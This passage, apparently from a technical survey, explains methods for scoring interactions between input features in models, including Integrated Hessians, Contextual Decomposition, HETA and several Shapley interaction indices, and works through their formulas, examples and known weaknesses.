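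One score per feature is enough if the model is additive, meaning each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever other features are present. All the Möbius terms for groups of features are then zero. *Shapley Residuals* describes the Shapley value as a projection of the coalition values onto additive models, and measures the part the projection discards. This residual is zero for every feature only if the model is additive.

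An alternative is to score groups of words together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions fail on some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a more general negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024. They consider a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near the current input, such as whether raising a loan applicant's income would raise or lower the predicted chance of approval.

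The main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes IG and SHAP. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could have been any of a rich class of functions, which can follow the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and any simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

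Under these conditions, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Any such test can be at least as likely to detect a behaviour in some model in the class that lacks it as in a model that has it.

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the score any desired value. A one-variable example from Kumar and colleagues shows why this is possible. Let $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, let the input be $x = 1$, and let the baseline be the average output over a standard normal distribution. The output is 2 and the baseline is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. The output is already at its maximum, so any change to $x$ lowers it, but a person might conclude from the positive score that a higher $x$ would raise it.

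This example has only one feature, so the theorem's problem can arise without interactions. The score correctly measures the feature's total contribution, but it is a mistake to read it as a local response. When several features interact, a complete score also doesn't determine what happens when one of them is removed.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and scores might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$. Under their conditions, a complete and linear score gets the sign of the local slope wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

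They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. None of the experiments used text.

Despite the theorem, attributions remain reliable for linear models, and gradients for very small changes. A user can also run the model on many altered inputs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

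Restricting the class of possible models can also make explanations more informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. They proved that SHAP scores are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative if the model's slope can't change too quickly from one point to the next.

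For an additive model, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to the current output exactly, relative to its average. But they show that if each feature's function can be an arbitrarily deep tree, these scores are uninformative about other inputs, because the functions could do almost anything there.

### Is an average still worth having?

One reply is that no summary preserves everything. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats attributions as statistics of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. A mean doesn't determine the data either, and people still find it useful.

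The Shapley value of 0 for "bad" is the correct average of its effects in the two orders, −0.8 and +0.8, but it describes neither effect. Additive scores are a reasonable summary if interactions are small or the reader wants an average over contexts. For negation, they combine two opposite effects, and a reader will easily mistake the result for evidence that the word is irrelevant.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a statistic needs a clear interpretation and that most attribution methods lack one, so they don't regard the statistical view as a general defence of attribution. The methods are all said to show which features are important, but their results often differ, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

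### Contextual Decomposition

An early attempt to go beyond single-word scores in language came from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*. Their method, Contextual Decomposition, scores any phrase in a text that an LSTM has classified. It splits the network's state after each word into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

$\beta_t$ comes only from the phrase, and $\gamma_t$ comes from everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase.

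An LSTM updates its memory by multiplying new content by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much gets in. The method writes both the gate and the content as a phrase part plus a remainder, and multiplies out:

$$(i_p + i_r)(g_p + g_r) = i_p g_p + i_p g_r + i_r g_p + i_r g_r$$

Leaving aside constant terms, only $i_p g_p$ goes into $\beta$, and the other three products go into $\gamma$. The gate and the content are nonlinear functions of sums, so the method first has to divide each function's output among the parts of its input. It averages each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could be added, as the Shapley value does. This takes little computation because there are only two to four parts. After the last word, the classifier's weights turn $\beta$ into a score for the phrase.

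Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and Yelp business reviews. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Gradient times input, IG and ablation all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

They then looked for film reviews with a long phrase whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's, according to human labels. The phrases covered between one and two thirds of the review. For each method, the researchers measured how well its scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation):

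| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Single-feature ablation | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 |

IG gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

To score negation, the researchers took the score of the negation word and the negated phrase together and subtracted their separate scores, which is the mixed difference again. The results clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film", where negation makes the sentiment positive, from phrases such as "isn't very interesting". Ablation can also produce interaction scores, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

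However, the phrase test doesn't show that IG was wrong about the network. The labels give the sentiment of the phrase, whereas IG measures its contribution within a particular review. In the invented table, "bad" has a negative meaning but adds 0.8 when it follows "not", so a positive score could be accurate. Contextual Decomposition matches the labels better partly because it leaves out the phrase's interactions with the rest of the text.

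The split is also only approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, points to errors in how it divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. According to Jumelet and Zuidema, later extensions that score interactions do so only between groups of adjacent words. Contextual Decomposition relies on LSTM gates, and Janizek and colleagues saw no straightforward way to apply it to a transformer's attention layers. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, works with any network that has usable second derivatives.

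## How do Integrated Hessians score pairs of words?

Integrated Hessians (IH) score a pair of words by applying Integrated Gradients (IG) twice. The first pass scores each word, and the second divides that score among all the words in the text. This produces a table with a row and a column for every word. Janizek and colleagues developed the method because the obvious score for a pair, its entry in the Hessian at the input, is often zero.

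### The plain Hessian at the input

The gradient measures the local effect of a single feature, and the Hessian entry for two features measures their local interaction. Both fail under saturation. Where the network's output is flat, the gradient is zero and stays zero, so the Hessian is zero too. Janizek and colleagues trained an exclusive-or network whose output is flat around all four of its inputs, so the Hessian shows no interaction at any of them.

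ReLU networks cause a further problem because they are piecewise linear. Within each piece the slopes are constant, so all second derivatives are zero, even where the output isn't flat. The slopes change only at the boundaries between pieces, and an input almost never lies exactly on a boundary. For example, the capped sum $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ has an interaction of −1 at $(1, 1)$, but its Hessian there is zero.

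### Integrated Gradients applied to itself

Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the IG score of feature $i$: the distance $x_i - x'_i$ multiplied by the feature's average slope over all positions $\alpha$ on the path. People usually compute this number for one input, but it is also a function of the input. If "not" changes, the score of "bad" changes. The score therefore has its own gradient, and IG can explain it like any other output:

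$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i(x))$$

For two different features, the first step is to differentiate $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$. Moving $x_j$ a little moves the point at position $\alpha$ on the path by only $\alpha$ times as much, so the chain rule adds a factor of $\alpha$. With $H_{ij}$ as the Hessian entry for the two features, the result is

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\, H_{ij}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

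The second step averages this slope along the path from the baseline to the input. At position $t$ on that path, the distance $x_i - x'_i$ has shrunk to $t(x_i - x'_i)$, and the inner path ends there rather than at $x$. Multiplying by $x_j - x'_j$ gives

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha t\, H_{ij}\big(x' + \alpha t(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha\, dt$$

The cell that pairs a feature with itself has an extra term, because $x_i$ also appears in the factor in front of the integral:

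$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha\, dt + (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha t\, H_{ii}\, d\alpha\, dt$$

with the derivatives again taken at $x' + \alpha t(x - x')$. For text, a program scores every pair of numbers from two words' embeddings and adds up the results.

Because IG is complete, each row of the table adds up to that word's IG score, and the whole table adds up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Janizek and colleagues call the second property interaction completeness. They call the diagonal cell $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect of feature $i$, which equals the feature's IG score minus its interactions with other features. When the second derivatives are continuous, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the table is symmetric and each pair's interaction is split equally between $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$.

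The positions $\alpha$ and $t$ matter only through their product $u = \alpha t$, so the double integral reduces to a single one:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 (-u \ln u)\, H_{ij}\big(x' + u(x - x')\big)\, du$$

The weight $-u \ln u$ is zero at both ends of the path and largest at $u \approx 0.37$, so IH gives the most weight to curvature about a third of the way from the baseline to the input. This keeps a saturated stretch near the input from hiding an interaction, but interactions that arise late on the path add little to the score.

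### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

The path crosses the corners of a ReLU network, but a program that samples points along it will almost never land on one. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth version, SoftPlus, when they compute the explanation:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the SoftPlus curve more like a ReLU. Its second derivative is a bump around $z = 0$ with a height of $\beta/4$. The area under the bump is always 1 because the slope rises from 0 to 1, so SoftPlus spreads out the ReLU's bend without changing its total size. The network needs no retraining, and earlier research proved that replacing ReLU with SoftPlus barely changes a network's outputs or first-order attributions.

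For the capped sum with $\beta = 10$, each of the two off-diagonal cells is about −0.17. Their sign is right, but their total of −0.34 is only about a third of the interaction of −1. The two main effects are 0.67 each, so the table adds up to 1.

A tall, narrow bump is easy to miss, so a larger $\beta$ requires more sample points. For a network with one SoftPlus layer, Janizek and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of points that grows with $\beta^2$. Smoother units also reduced the number needed in random networks with five and ten hidden layers, where fewer than 300 points were generally enough and about 50 were often enough. Models that already use smooth units, such as GELU, don't need them replaced.

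### Tests with known interactions

Deleting two features is a poor test of an interaction score, because it also removes their separate effects. In $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1\,x_3 x_4$ with all inputs at 1, deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers the output most, but only $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact. Janizek and colleagues instead generated data with ten features and a label made of 20 weighted pair terms. They trained a network on the data and used each method to rank the pairs. Then they multiplied the highest-ranked terms in the label by random noise, retrained the network and measured the error. The error rises fastest when a method ranks the largest terms first.

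They repeated this with products, maxima, minima, and the tanh and cosine of a sum. IH beat the plain Hessian, Contextual Decomposition, and a method that reads interactions from the weights of the first layer. The paper's main text says IH beat all existing methods, but the appendix reports that a sampled Shapley interaction index did just as well.

A second test used five features and all ten pairs. It compared each method's scores with the true terms for individual inputs, using rank correlation:

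| Method | Sum of products | Sum of minima and maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Plain Hessian | 0.008 | −0.086 |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The plain Hessian probably did so badly on products because it wasn't multiplied by the inputs, not because of saturation. The second derivative of $10\,x_1x_2$ is 10 everywhere, but the term itself can be positive or negative depending on the inputs. The Hessian has to be multiplied by both inputs to match it, just as a gradient has to be multiplied by the input to measure a contribution. The paper describes the method as inputs times Hessian, but that should have scored close to 1 here, so the table seems to show the raw Hessian. When the researchers averaged the size of each score over the dataset, the plain Hessian ranked the pairs perfectly in both columns.

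The low scores in the second column may partly reflect the choice of ground truth. At $(2, 1)$, the term $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is 2, but its interaction relative to a zero baseline is $2 - 2 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If the researchers compared scores with the term's full value, even an exact interaction score would do poorly.

In a timing test on 1,000 inputs, Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods with few features but scaled better, because the others run the model separately for each pair of features. With 500 features, even a rough sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take an estimated 1,000 hours.

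### "Not bad" and "painfully funny"

For text, Janizek and colleagues trained two models to classify sentences from film reviews. DistilBERT, which had been pretrained on a large amount of text, reached 90.7% accuracy on the validation set. A convolutional network trained from scratch, which looks at short runs of words, reached 82%.

Given "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted positive sentiment with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network predicted negative sentiment with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network's interactions were mostly negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". The researchers conclude that DistilBERT had learned how negation works but the convolutional network hadn't fully learned it.

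The tables had to differ, because completeness requires each table's scores to add up to its own model's output, and the outputs had opposite signs. Completeness doesn't require the difference to appear at "not" and "bad", so its location is evidence. But this evidence comes from one sentence, and the paper doesn't check the scores by deleting words.

In another review, DistilBERT gave "painfully" a negative score on its own but a large positive interaction with "funny" in "painfully funny". Other pairs were harder to explain. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may have been too limited, or that the model had learned interactions among three or more words, which a table of pairs can't show.

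### Saturation appearing as an interaction

DistilBERT's confidence that "a bad movie" is negative was 0.9981. Adding "terrible", then "awful", then "horrible" raised it only to 0.9984. The adjectives all had positive interactions with one another, although each is negative. A floor on the output produces positive interactions because once one adjective has pushed the output to the floor, the next can't lower it by as much as it would alone.

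The capped sum with its sign reversed behaves the same way. Let $f = -\min(1, x_1 + \dots + x_n)$ for $n$ adjectives, each with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Adjectives | Output | IG score of each | Sum of all interaction cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.50 | +0.35 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.33 | +0.73 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.25 | +1.04 |

As the number of words grows, IG divides the same total among them, and the interaction cells measure how much the words overlap. With two or more adjectives, a gradient or a single ablation would give each one a score of zero.

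The softmax can create such interactions by itself. Suppose the log-odds of "negative" are 0 at the baseline and each of two adjectives adds 3, with no interaction. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.953 with either adjective and to 0.998 with both, so its mixed difference is −0.41. An interaction score therefore depends on whether a researcher explains the probability or the log-odds. The softmax can't fully explain the DistilBERT example, because the log-odds also rose only from about 6.3 to 6.4 as the three adjectives were added.

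### Interactions that leak into main effects

The main criticism of IH is that it reports part of an interaction as main effects. The function $f = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero is a pure interaction, because its output is zero whenever either input is missing. Its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the weight $-u \ln u$ integrates to $\tfrac{1}{4}$, so

$$\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,x_1x_2$$

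By symmetry and completeness, each of the two diagonal cells also gets a quarter of the product, so the method counts half of it as main effects that don't exist.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the general rule. They start from functions made of products of powers, such as $x_1x_2^2$, where $m_i$ is the exponent of feature $i$ and $M$ is the sum of the exponents. IG gives feature $i$ a share of $m_i/M$. Applying it twice gives

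$$\text{main effect of } i: \frac{m_i^2}{M^2} \qquad\qquad \text{pair } i, j: \frac{2\,m_i m_j}{M^2}$$

where the pair's share combines both cells. For $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$, the exponents in the second term are 1 and 2. A ninth of that term leaks into the main effect of $x_1$ and four ninths into the main effect of $x_2$:

| | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
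| Integrated Hessians | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Leakage gets worse as the exponents become more unequal. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, 98% of the output goes to the main effect of $x_1$ and only 2% to the pair.

IH can even give an interaction the wrong sign. For $x_1x_2 - 2\,x_1x_2^9$ at $(1, 1)$, the interaction is $1 - 2 = -1$. IH assigns the pair half of the first term but only 18% of the second, so the pair's score is $0.5 - 0.36 = +0.14$. The negative term's curvature is mostly near the input, where IH gives curvature little weight.

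If two features never act jointly, their mixed derivative is zero everywhere, so their IH score is zero too. A non-zero off-diagonal cell therefore shows that the pair takes part in some joint effect, perhaps with other features. A large main effect, however, doesn't show that a word matters by itself.

### The Sum of Powers alternative

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a function a pure interaction of a group of features if it depends on every feature in the group and no others, and is zero whenever any feature in the group is at its baseline. The Möbius terms split any function into pure interactions. A method that scores groups of up to two features should then assign a pure interaction of two features entirely to that pair, but IH doesn't.

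Their first repair, augmented IH, calculates separate and pair effects directly by mixed differences, and applies IH only to what remains. This fixes both examples above, but some of the effect of interactions among three or more features is still counted in main effects.

Their second, Sum of Powers, gives those larger effects only to pairs. For a product of powers of $s \geq 3$ features, the pair $i, j$ gets a share of

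$$\frac{m_i + m_j}{(s-1)\,M}$$

The methods divide three simple products as follows:

| Function | Part | IH | Augmented IH | Sum of Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | Pair | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| | Each main effect | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2^2$ | Pair | 4/9 | 1 | 1 |
| | Main effects | 1/9 and 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | Each pair | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| | Each main effect | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |

Sum of Powers keeps interactions out of the main effects by assigning them to pairs, which makes pair effects look larger than they are. In $x_1x_2x_3$, no two features have any effect without the third, but Sum of Powers still gives each pair a third of the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose.

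They extend these rules to other smooth functions through the Taylor series around the baseline, which writes a function as an infinite sum of products of powers. They also prove that how a linear method divides these products fully determines its scores, provided its scores on the Taylor approximations converge to its score on the function. But the series may not converge at the input. For SoftPlus with $\beta = 10$, the series around zero converges only for inputs within about 0.31 of zero. The shares are exact for polynomials, but for a real network they are better seen as an illustration of how each method behaves.

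### Does the Shapley–Taylor index approximate it?

The order-2 Shapley–Taylor index, an interaction score computed from coalition values, is a different quantity from the IH integral, though Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey wrongly calls it "a coalition-sampling approximation" of that integral. The two differ on the survey's running example, $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. The index gives the pair 1 and each main effect 0, while IH gives the pair $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and each main effect $\tfrac{1}{4}$. Both results are exact, so more sampling wouldn't bring them closer.

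The Shapley value applied to itself, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also analyse, is a closer match to IH. For $x_1x_2$ it gives the same $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The two methods give different results when the exponents differ, because the Shapley value depends only on whether a feature is present. It divides $x_1x_2^2$ exactly as it divides $x_1x_2$. The gradient-based counterpart of the Shapley–Taylor index is Sum of Powers.

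### Second derivatives in a transformer

A prompt of 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has about 2.1 million inputs, so its Hessian has about 4.4 trillion entries. IH doesn't need them individually. Let $\delta_j$ contain the embedding change for token $j$ and zeros everywhere else. At one point on the path, the quantity to average for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_i^\top H\, \delta_j$$

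A single Hessian-vector product, $H\delta_j$, gives this for token $j$ paired with every other token. The full table takes one product per token at each point, or 25,600 products for 512 tokens and 50 points. Each product takes roughly one forward pass and two backward passes. Zhang and Wang use the same operation to correct attribution patching.

For short texts, calculating mixed differences directly takes much less compute than IH. A five-word sentence needs one run for the baseline, five for single words and ten for pairs, for a total of 16. IH needs 1,280 Hessian-vector products for the same sentence with the 256 sample points that Janizek and colleagues used for DistilBERT. At 512 tokens, IH takes less compute, because mixed differences need more than 131,000 runs. Mixed differences don't leak, but they require running the model on texts with almost every word missing.

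### Third-order scores

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats IG as an operation that turns one function into another, so it can be repeated any number of times. Applying it twice gives IH, and applying it three times gives a score for every triple of features. Summing these third-order scores over one feature gives the second-order scores.

They tested this on 500 noisy samples from a function of eight features. The function adds two single-feature terms ($x_4$ and $x_5$), one pairwise term ($x_5x_6$) and two three-way terms ($x_6x_7x_8$ and $3x_1x_2x_3$). After fitting a statistical model to the samples, they recovered the expected groups of interacting features. They also applied the second-order version to house prices in Taipei, where distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude seemed to act jointly. They didn't test language models.

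Repeating IG reduces leakage only gradually. Under Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's rule, the share of $x_1x_2$ that leaks into main effects falls from a half at second order to a quarter at third order and an eighth at fourth. At third order, only two ninths of $x_1x_2x_3$ reaches the cells for the full triple, and most of the rest goes to pairs. The number of cells also grows quickly, reaching 8,000 at third order for a text of 20 tokens.

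### HETA: curvature without pairs

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, published in April 2026, uses second derivatives on language models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it still gives one score per token. The score for token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(w_1 S_i + w_2 K_i)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted word through attention. $K_i$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. $S_i$ measures curvature. The default weights are equal.

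To estimate $S_i$, the method fills token $i$'s part of a vector with random values of +1 and −1, multiplies the vector by the Hessian, and adds up the absolute values in token $i$'s part of the result. This measures how the output curves as the token itself changes, but leaves out the parts of the Hessian that link one token to another. For $f = x_1x_2$, both curvature scores would therefore be zero. The appendix to the HETA paper defines $S_i$ differently, using whole rows of the Hessian, which include those links. But the appendix's argument that the scores approximately add up relies on the links being negligible.

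The curvature term also doesn't solve saturation, although the paper includes it partly for that purpose. The Hessian is taken at the input, so on a flat piece of a ReLU network it is zero, like the gradient. The slope and curvature are also close to zero in the paper's smooth example, $\log(1 + e^z)$ with $z$ far below zero. At $z = -6$, both are about 0.0025. The masking term can still detect a saturated token, because computing it involves making a large change to the input and rerunning the model.

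The paper's experiments suggest that curvature helps mainly in combination with the other terms. In one comparison, HETA did worse on all four measures with all the weight on curvature than with all the weight on masking. Agreement with labels of the important words, for example, was 0.68 for curvature, 0.82 for masking and 0.89 for equal weights. Removing curvature from the full method lowered a similar measure from 0.81 to 0.72.

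HETA's lead over other methods depends heavily on the test. One test measures how much the output shifts when important tokens are partly hidden. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on this test, and no other method scored above 2.05. In a standard deletion test on the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, the next best method 0.59 and IG 0.52.

For 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,280 seconds on GPT-J. Approximating the Hessian and splitting the text into overlapping windows cut this to 610 seconds with little loss of quality. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers calculated curvature only in the last six layers. The timings appear rough, since the HETA paper lists 455 seconds for GPT-J at both 512 and 1,024 tokens.

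## How do Shapley interaction indices score pairs and groups?

Shapley interaction indices score a pair or larger group of words by averaging its mixed difference over many versions of the text, each with a different set of other words removed. Unlike Integrated Hessians, they need no derivatives, only the model's output on each altered text. Researchers have proposed several of these indices, which can give the same pair different scores even when computed exactly.

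### Averaging over contexts

How strongly two words interact can depend on the context, meaning the other words present. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains all three words of "over the moon" and 0 otherwise. Without "the", every output is 0, so the mixed difference for "over" and "moon" is 0. With "the", it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, met the same problem in game theory, where two players may gain from cooperating in some coalitions and lose in others. Their index takes an average. For a context $T$, the mixed difference is

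$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

and the Shapley interaction index of the pair is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

The weights for each context size add up to $1/(n-1)$, split equally among the contexts of that size. In a ten-word text, the single context with no other words has a weight of 1/9, and the 70 contexts with four other words share another 1/9. "Over" and "moon" have only two contexts, each with a weight of 1/2, so their index is 1/2.

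For a group $S$ of any size, the index averages the corresponding higher-order difference:

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!} \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

With one feature in $S$, this is the Shapley value.

Grabisch and Roubens derived the index from four axioms. Three carry over from single-feature scores: linearity, symmetry, and the dummy axiom, under which a feature that acts independently of all others has no interactions. The fourth, the recursive axiom, requires $I_{ij}$ to equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. In the invented "not bad" example, this difference is again 1.6. The index therefore measures how much one word's average contribution depends on whether another word is present.

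However, its scores don't add up to the model's output. The three words in "over the moon" have Shapley values of 1/3 each, which already sum to the full output of 1, and the three pairs add another 3/2. The excess grows with phrase length. If the output requires all $n$ words, each pair gets $1/(n-1)$ and the pairs together get $n/2$, which is 10 for a 20-word phrase. Pair scores can be compared with each other, but they aren't shares of the output.

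### Making the scores add up

Four axioms determine the Shapley value for single features: linearity, symmetry, dummy, and efficiency (the game-theory term for completeness). Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that many different interaction indices satisfy all four. The three indices below all satisfy efficiency, but each adds a different rule to determine a unique index.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group scored. They keep the original index for groups of that size and correct the scores of smaller groups. At second order, each word's score is its Shapley value minus half of its pair scores:

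$$\Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}$$

At higher orders, the corrections use the Bernoulli numbers. For "not bad", the formula gives −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and 1.6 for the pair. These values equal the two words' separate effects and their interaction.

For "over the moon", each pair keeps its 1/2 and each word gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The total is now 1, but the words have negative scores only to offset the pairs' excess, even though no word lowers the output in any context. These scores divide each word's Shapley value into separate and shared parts, because adding half of each of a word's pair scores to its own score restores its Shapley value of 1/3. The single-word scores are no longer Shapley values. At third order, the group of three gets 1 and everything else gets 0, as in the Möbius transform.

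The Shapley–Taylor index leaves a word's score clean and lets the pairs absorb the rest. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give up the recursive axiom and require instead that the joint effect of a large group go only to groups of the maximum size scored. At second order, each word gets its separate effect, $v(i) - v(\varnothing)$, and each pair gets

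$$ST_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\Delta_{ij}v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

The Shapley-Taylor index of a pair is its average mixed difference when words are added in random order and the context is the words added before both members of the pair. "The" comes before both "over" and "moon" in a third of the orders, so the pair gets 1/3 and the individual words get 0. The original Shapley interaction index adds the pair as a single unit, so "the" comes first in half the orders and the pair gets 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor index is named after the Taylor series, with the pair scores corresponding to the remainder term.

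Faith-Shap treats scoring as a prediction problem. It chooses scores for all groups of up to $\ell$ words so that, for any coalition, adding the scores of the groups inside it comes as close as possible to the model's output. Tsai and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le \ell} E_T\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and require an exact match for the empty and the full text, which makes the index efficient. With $\ell = 1$, the solution is the Shapley value. Faith-Shap gives up both the recursive axiom and the Shapley–Taylor rule in exchange for this best fit.

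The solution has a closed form, which is simple when $\ell = 2$. Each word and each pair starts with its own Möbius term. A larger group of $t$ words with Möbius term $F$ then adds the following to every pair and every word inside it:

$$\text{pair: } \frac{6}{t(t+1)}\,F \qquad\qquad \text{word: } -\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}\,F$$

In "over the moon", the only non-zero term is $F = 1$ for the full phrase, with $t = 3$, so each pair scores $6/12 = 1/2$ and each word scores $-2/12 = -1/6$.

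These match the second-order n-Shapley values, but the match ends with a phrase of four words that works the same way:

| Index | Word (3-word phrase) | Pair (3-word phrase) | Total | Word (4-word phrase) | Pair (4-word phrase) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley, second order | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
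| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

The fit explains Faith-Shap's negative word scores. If we use the scores to predict the output for part of the three-word phrase, we get:

| Words present | Actual output | Shapley–Taylor prediction | Faith-Shap prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley–Taylor is exact for single words but very inaccurate for pairs. Faith-Shap spreads the error over single words and pairs, and halves the total squared error from 1/3 to 1/6.

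### When does the choice of index matter?

The choice of index doesn't matter if the model has no interactions among three or more words. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model's interactions involve at most n features, n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same scores at order n, which are the model's actual separate and joint effects. This holds if removed features are filled in independently of the ones that remain. So if two of these indices disagree at order n on a text, the model must have interactions among more than n words there. Agreement doesn't rule out such interactions, since n-Shapley and Faith-Shap agree on "over the moon" at second order.

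When there are larger interactions, the indices differ in how much they rely on each kind of context. These are the total weights of three context sizes in a pair's score, for a ten-word text:

| Other words present | Original index and n-Shapley | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| 8 | 11% | 2% | 5% |

The Shapley–Taylor index gives the most weight to nearly empty texts. Tsai and colleagues argue that this can be misleading. In their example, a task needs at least two people, so one person alone achieves nothing. Each of 11 people adds 1 to the payoff, but each pair on the team reduces it by 0.1 because the two may not get along.

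Shapley–Taylor gives each person a score of 0 and each pair +0.1, even though larger teams lose 0.1 for every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, which is much closer to how the payoff was built. If the loss rises to 0.2 per pair, the full team's payoff and all the Shapley–Taylor scores are 0, even though smaller teams still earn something.

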